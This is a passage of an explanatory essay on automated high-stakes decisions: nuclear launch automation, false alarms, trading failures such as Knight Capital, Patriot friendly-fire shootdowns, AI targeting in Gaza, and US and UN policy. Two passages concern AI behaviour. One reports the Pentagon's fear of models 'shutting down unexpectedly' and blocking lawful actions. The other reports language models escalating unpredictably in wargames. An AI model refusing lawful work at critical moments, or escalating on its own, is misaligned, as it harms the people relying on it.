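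In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that the response to the proposal had been "mostly critical". The two authors still renewed it in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), presenting AI as a partial solution.

### Do automated threats work better?

If Schelling was right, people should be more willing to give in to an automated threat than to the same threat from a leader who could still reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with two surveys of the public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. This first version of the scenario did not mention a nuclear response.

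They then read a version in which Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crossed that line. In one form of the threat, Putin would still decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action. Each member of the public saw one form, while the MPs saw both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat from Putin.

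| Survey | Did nuclear use seem more likely? | Were people less willing to cross the line? | Did an accidental launch seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by 9 points | No significant difference |

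In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that the first effect was over 13 points among the public. They describe a sample of more than 1,000, so the figure probably comes from the 2024 survey. That survey was also a fairer test than the 2023 version, which explicitly said that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The 2024 survey left this out because a real system might include an override.

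The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% under either form of the threat, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could reason with the machine, or may have thought that backing down from a computer would be easier to explain to voters. The surveys didn't test either explanation. The effect was also small (0.18 points) on the full seven-point scale that the MPs used.

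The scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which made the automated threat easier to believe. A real government would have to convince its opponent of this. It would be unlikely to publish the source code, which might reveal weaknesses, and it would have a good reason to bluff, since a fake system could bring the same benefits without the danger. The experiments therefore show what happens when people believe in the commitment, but provide little evidence of how often they would believe in it.

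Nuclear threats also caused a backlash. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. But the automated threat did not affect these attitudes significantly more than Putin's threat did, so the backlash seems to come from making a nuclear threat at all. Automation did make the public more afraid of an accident. That fear might discourage a government from building such a system, or it might help the threat work, as with the mountaineer near the edge.

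### Four false alarms

The fear of accidents has some basis, since warning systems have reported several attacks that were not happening. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. American bomber and missile forces went on alert and an emergency command aircraft took off, according to Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape into the live system. Tensions were low, so people doubted the warning from the beginning. The alert was cancelled because radars and satellites showed no missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

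An aide's phone call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, during one of these alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to this incident and says that Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when the correction came. Kimball places the aide's call in June 1980.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered crews to their aircraft to start their engines, although NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. The display cleared, but false missiles then reappeared, in different numbers at different command centres. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater later reported that all the command posts on the conference call were convinced the data were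 wrong. That is hard to reconcile with the decision of an officer at the Pentagon to raise the call to a higher level of alert. An airborne command post also took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

The cause was a faulty 47-cent chip that put the digit 2 into messages about the number of incoming missiles, which NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines were working. Three days later the fault came back while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. Direct readings from the sensors stopped both alarms from going further, and the crews could easily shut down any engines they had started. In a memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but said there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous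 computer information.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the warning was a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. The system showed only five missiles, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show the danger of relying on immature warning systems. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack.

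On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, reportedly for the first time in a real alert. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

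In 1979, 1980 and 1995, people could compare the warning with other evidence or with later readings from the same sensors. Petrov had much less evidence and mainly had to judge whether the report made sense. These four cases don't show that people always catch the error, since a failure might have left nobody to write about it. And if Hart and Goldwater were right about June 1980, the alert went up a level even though everyone on the call already thought the data were false, which reflects poorly on human judgment.

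### How often an alarm would be real

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the system detects 99% of attacks, and the chance of a serious false alarm is 5% a year. Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms. A machine that launched on every alarm would therefore be wrong about 98% of the time.

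Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one correct alarm to those 99. Engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one in a thousand years for even half of all alarms to be real. A separate sensor helps much more. Suppose it fails independently of the first, also detects 99% of attacks, and confirms only one false alarm in a hundred. Launching only when both agree would then leave 98 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about a third of the confirmed alarms would still be false. The radars had this role in 1979.

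The odds that an alarm is real also depend on world events. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a given week might be 1%, while the chance of a false alarm would still be about 0.1%. About 91% of alarms would then be real. This gives some support to a system like Perimeter that leaders switch on only in a crisis. But false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because more aircraft and missiles are moving around, and the people who might catch one would be more likely to believe it.

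Small yearly risks build up over time. If people and safeguards keep nine out of ten false alarms from causing a launch, a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm leaves a 0.5% yearly chance of an accidental launch. The chance of getting through 30 years without one is 0.995^30, or 86%. The chance of at least one accidental launch is therefore 14% over 30 years and 39% over a century. The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that one year's outcome does not affect the next.

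On these numbers, automated retaliation seems to add more risk than it removes. Even if it deterred every attack, it would remove a yearly risk of only 0.1%, or about 3% over 30 years, while adding the 14% risk of an accidental launch. The chance of an attack without the machine may be higher than 0.1%. But if an accidental launch is as bad as an attack, that chance would have to be above 0.5% a year for the machine to reduce the overall risk, and the machine would have to prevent nearly all of it. None of these rates is well known, so the comparison is more useful than the exact percentages.

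### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

Singer considers the worry misplaced, because leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders who proposed it would face public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. AI systems are easy to deceive with manipulated data, and there are no records of past nuclear wars to train them on.

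This is convincing for a leader who is alive and in touch with the armed forces, but less so for one who expects to be dead. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, also thinks fully autonomous launch is unlikely, but points out that Perimeter is an exception. American presidents have also delegated the decision in advance, though to people. According to Blair, US commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, much the same conditions that would trigger Perimeter.

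Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not automate a launch, but they describe some who might. A government that fears losing a conventional war quickly may want to guarantee its response. One that is already losing may gamble on a frightening threat. An autocrat who distrusts the generals may prefer a machine to a subordinate. Ford adds that automation might make sense once all-out nuclear war has begun and the remaining task is to destroy enemy missiles before they can launch, because speed then matters much more than judgment about the opponent's intentions.

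### When the choice remains but the advice is automated

A president can keep the final decision and still depend on software for nearly everything that goes into it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in their understanding of events. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is especially concerned about systems outside the nuclear chain, such as those that analyse conventional intelligence. Their errors can spread into a nuclear assessment without the leader knowing AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

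An early example of this kind of influence is VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union built to estimate the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm what their officials already believed. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the program's bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. People were in control throughout, but the program had helped convince them that they were in danger.

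Software could also narrow the choice by producing the list of responses. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, worries that leaders will receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms, with minutes to pick one. Ford points out, however, that the existing list is already short, and that staff can do little in those minutes to build a new option if the president wants to spare certain targets. AI might develop such options and estimate the civilian deaths from each, which would give the president more to deliberate about. The effect probably depends on details such as whether the list includes waiting and whether anyone can see how the software reached its estimates.

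Faster advice may not leave more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a Washington meeting where experts considered decision support one of the riskier uses of AI. One panelist argued that slow diplomatic exchanges can calm a crisis because they give both sides time to hold back. If AI saves five minutes of analysis, the military can use them to check the warning or to launch sooner, and both are consistent with the commitment to human control.

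### What governments have promised

By late 2026, the five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers had all made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. Most of the statements are short:

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | To keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
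| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | To maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear states to adopt policies under which AI will not start such decisions on its own |
| May 2026 | Russia | Says that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" |
| 2026 | United States | To keep a human in the loop in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |

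Kimball's July speech gives the wording of these statements. The list contains no separate national pledge from India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, so it is weaker than a ban.

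No binding treaty covers the subject yet. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version dropped it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote in September that governments had no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to the principle of human control.

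The missing definitions matter because, as Su and colleagues found, states have not specified which actions must stay under human oversight. The American and British wording covers both the decision and the information that goes into it, whereas the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision. Russia's wording could arguably allow Perimeter, since human leaders decide when to switch it on. An outside inspector would find it very hard to check any of these promises, for the same reason that a government would struggle to prove it had automated its threat.

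## Decisions that take effect before anyone can intervene: trading and weapons

A nuclear alarm may leave only minutes to decide, but Petrov had enough time to doubt the warning. Trading software can complete thousands of trades before anyone has read the first alert, and a missile may hit a ship while its crew is still discussing what is on the radar. People in these settings often have the power to stop the system but too little time to use it.

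The harm from a fault depends on how fast the system acts, how much damage each action does, and how long people take to stop it:

harm = actions per second × average harm per action × (seconds to notice + seconds to understand + seconds to stop)

On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reports these figures. They work out at about 1,480 trades per second and a loss of about $115 per trade. The table assumes a steady rate and shows how much would have happened before a person responded.

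| Delay | What a person might do in that time | Trades completed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a second | Press a stop button as soon as a light comes on | 370 | $43,000 |
| 10 seconds | Read an alert and see that it is serious | 14,800 | $1.7 million |
| 5 minutes | Telephone a manager and agree to disconnect | 444,000 | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | Try to find the fault while the system runs | 4 million | $460 million |

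Automated systems can also make an error larger by reacting to one another. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in. Each round raised both prices by about 27%. From a starting price of $100, it would take 52 rounds to reach the $23.7 million that Eisen saw. The sellers changed their prices about once a day, but at one round a second the same rise would have taken less than a minute.

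How far an error grows depends on the size of each reaction compared with the action that triggered it. If each reaction is half as large as the one before, an initial error of 1 grows to a total of 2 before the reactions die out, and if each is 90% as large, the total reaches 10. If each reaction is larger than the one before, the error keeps growing until someone intervenes or one side runs out of money or ammunition.

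### Knight Capital

Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors starting on 1 August.

The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The programmers reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

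Knight began copying the new code to its eight SMARS servers on 27 July. A technician missed one of them, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error called "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

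When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges without detecting that it had already bought or sold enough. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up at the market opening in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account collected such positions from several sources, so they couldn't tell where these came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to understand the problem while SMARS was still trading, and this seems to have taken most of the 45 minutes.

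In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural guess, since the software had worked the day before and the new code was the obvious change. But incoming orders still carried the reused marker, so the removal made things worse by causing those seven servers to run Power Peg as well.

By the time Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors paid too much or received too little.

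Requiring human approval would have been a poor defence here. At five seconds each, a person would have needed 231 days without a break to approve the 4 million trades, and few would have looked suspicious because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. At that pace, a person could have approved the 212 customer orders behind the trades in 18 minutes, but the fault was in how SMARS handled those orders, not in the orders themselves.

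An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight should have carried out a wider review after October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. Instead, it made changes aimed at that mistake.

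Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Markets were already nervous about European government debt that day, and no single firm's software was responsible for the crash. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

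At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor could have sold them as a block or managed the sale personally, but used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

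The rule made sense only if high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first but did not want to keep them, and soon began selling to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds from 2:45:13 but increased their holdings by only about 200. At 9%, that trading would have justified selling another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as those traders had added to their holdings. The algorithm's selling therefore led to more trading, which made it sell faster.

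At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling. The pause may have helped by breaking the chain of reactions and giving buyers time to place orders, in which case some of the benefit of a pause doesn't depend on deliberation. It is hard to be sure from one case, since the price might have been about to recover anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if there were major news.

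The pause also did not protect the rest of the market. Many firms' systems stopped trading individual shares when they detected unusual prices, which was sensible for each firm but left very few buyers. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. According to the official report, the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values shortly before. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes an early theory that the New York Stock Exchange made the fall worse by slowing its trading when other exchanges did not. If one exchange slows down alone, sell orders may go to places with fewer buyers.

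People still disagree about the cause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes an early statement in which one market participant denied having disrupted the market, saying the E-Mini had risen during its trades. The timing of the large sale also casts doubt on how much of the fall it explains. By FOW's figures, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until 2:51. It must therefore have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The sale may have started the fall, but the lack of buyers at 2:45 seems to have mattered at least as much.

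In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from a house in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, so that other traders would overestimate how much selling there was. Sarao had done this on the day of the crash and later pleaded guilty, but many economists doubt that one trader's orders could have had such a large effect. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded in a 2017 paper that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Soon after the crash, Chilton had suggested in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* that no one factor was responsible, and called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover. Exchanges have since expanded such automatic halts, known as circuit breakers.

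### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

A missile strike can't be undone, unlike an absurd trade, which an exchange can cancel. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly planes and killed three people. Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. It can fire interceptors automatically or with an operator's consent.

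On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

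The crew saw what looked like a missile flying straight at them. The system sent an electronic signal to check whether the object was friendly but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew also had a poor view of what else was in the air. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

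The crew had completed training that taught them to recognise general types of threat, but it had not covered the specific threats in Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. They technically made the decision, but almost everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, explains that commanders had become more cautious after the Tornado was shot down and were keeping launchers on standby. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer had meant to prepare to shoot, and may not have realised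 that the battery would fire without another command.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook a friendly plane for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly. The same software would be much safer in a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly planes.

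The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then taking over at short notice. He also thought that crews need a lot of expertise to question a system like Patriot, but that the Army tended to give them too little training because the machine seemed to do most of the work. If he is right, switching the system from automatic to manual would not help much by itself.

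### When waiting is more dangerous

There is a good case for letting some defensive weapons fire by themselves. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. From there it arrives in 92 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, slightly less than the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds if it flies at 900. The ship has to launch its interceptors well before then, possibly against several missiles at once.

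A short hesitation can therefore lead to more deaths than a mistaken shot. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without an operator's approval, but the crew had left it on standby, so it could not fire. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either.

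People can also judge badly under this kind of pressure. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was a fighter about to attack. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The captain had to approve the shot, and he did so within a few minutes of the plane's take-off.

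Designers can make automatic defence safer by limiting what it may shoot at. A gun that fires only at small, fast objects heading for the ship at close range will rarely target an airliner. The crew can switch it on when they expect an attack and keep aircraft away from it. They decide beforehand under what conditions the gun may fire, and accept that they can't usefully intervene in each shot. This works much better on the open sea than in the crowded airspace over Kuwait.

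### Target lists

When software recommends whom or what to bomb, there is rarely a physical reason to decide within seconds. Delay still matters because people may move before a strike, but much of the time pressure comes from the number of targets that the software produces.

The best-known reports concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They also said the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred and finding that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.

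One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers called the human role a "rubber stamp". They also said that the army often bombed suspected militants at home, and that in the first weeks it would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no access to the records that could settle the dispute.

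If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take one person 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or between nine and ten years for one person and about six months for a team of 20. Even that seems a small amount of staff time for an army deciding whom to kill.

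Confirming that the target is a man would catch only a few errors. It would reveal that a phone had passed to a woman, but it would not identify a police officer, aid worker or relative whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's. To find those errors, the reviewer would need to examine the evidence behind the score, or evidence the software never had.

The United States is also trying to select targets faster. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes an Army corps that uses Maven, a Pentagon system that combines intelligence and suggests targets. The corps hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Maven's users estimated that about 20 people could do targeting work that had needed some 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people split 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each person would have 72 seconds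 per decision. That may be plenty of time to assess a tank in an open field, but it is probably too little to find out who is inside a house.

### When opposing systems react to each other

Some military analysts worry about a "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides escalate as quickly as prices fell in 2010. Suppose two countries each have a border system that answers incoming fire after ten seconds with 1.5 times as many shots. One system mistakes a flock of birds for a drone and fires once. After ten responses, or 100 seconds, the latest volley contains about 58 shots. If officials need five minutes to telephone the other side, the systems have time for 30 responses and will probably run out of ammunition before the call. If each system instead fired half as many shots as it received, the firing would end after about two shots in total.

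Scharre points out that a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has that authority over two armies at war. Each side would have to stop its own systems while the other's might still be firing. Opponents also keep their software secret, so neither can test beforehand how the two systems will react to each other.

Most of the evidence comes from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in a future Asia where both sides used autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A single game with human players who knew nobody would die can suggest how a crisis might go wrong, but not how often. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries, and all five models tested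 sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. These models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

War may escalate more slowly than a market because weapons take time to travel and reload, many need people to move them into range, and governments can choose not to connect a border sensor to anything that fires back. The danger of rapid escalation is probably greatest with cyberattacks, jamming and large numbers of drones. It also depends on what the system is allowed to do automatically. Shooting down an incoming drone usually gives the other side little reason to fire more, but bombing the place that launched it might. A country could automate the interception and require a person's consent for the counterattack, which would slow its counterattack somewhat but stop the chain of automatic responses on its own side.

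### What US policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

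The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch the weapon on, then leaving each shot to the machine. The weapon must stay within limits of time and place that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing, whereas Knight had no such limit on SMARS.

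Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military uses it, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this when the need is urgent. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption covers weapons such as Phalanx, on the reasoning that waiting for consent can be fatal.

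The word "appropriate" lets the policy cover both a gun that has seconds to fire and a strike that staff have planned for a week, but it sets no minimum time or evidence for a decision. People also still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions for this reason.

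The pressure to automate is growing. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and a memo then set deadlines for the work in early December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

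### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the supplier that makes the Claude models, fought over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to let the military use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "every lawful use", and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule on autonomous weapons than the government's directive, which permits them after review.

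In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain under two different laws. Anthropic sued, and by late November the courts had reached opposite results on the two designations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco strikes down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
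| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Lin found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government's lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons.

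The Pentagon worries about a false override, in which a model or its maker blocks a lawful action at a critical moment, while Anthropic worries about a wrong attack that nobody stops. The courts were deciding whether the government had acted within its powers, so neither ruling settles how reliable the models are. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

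### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of experts worked on a draft text from 2024 to 2026. According to ThePrint, the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This phrase is close to the American wording but adds "control", which suggests that a person should be able to affect what the weapon does as well as judge whether to use it. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

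The convention's review conference in November could have opened negotiations on a binding treaty, but it did not. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus among its 128 member states, so opposition from a few countries, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, because the people who wrote those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counted 98 states that favoured a binding agreement, though Jurist notes that some of these were only open to negotiating one.

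The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", which is fair in that the group now has a mandate to write an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Any binding protocol that the experts recommend in 2028 will need the same consensus, so the countries that blocked negotiations this year will be able to block it too.

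## Mass decisions without caseworkers, and the loss of people who can refuse

Welfare agencies and insurers rarely have to decide within seconds. When they remove the person who checks each case, they do it mainly to save money and get through more cases.

Automating decisions greatly increases the number of people that one mistaken rule can harm. If 100 caseworkers share 20,000 files a year and one of them misunderstands how to count irregular pay, that caseworker will mishandle about 200 files at most. The same misunderstanding in software can affect all 20,000.

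### Robodebt

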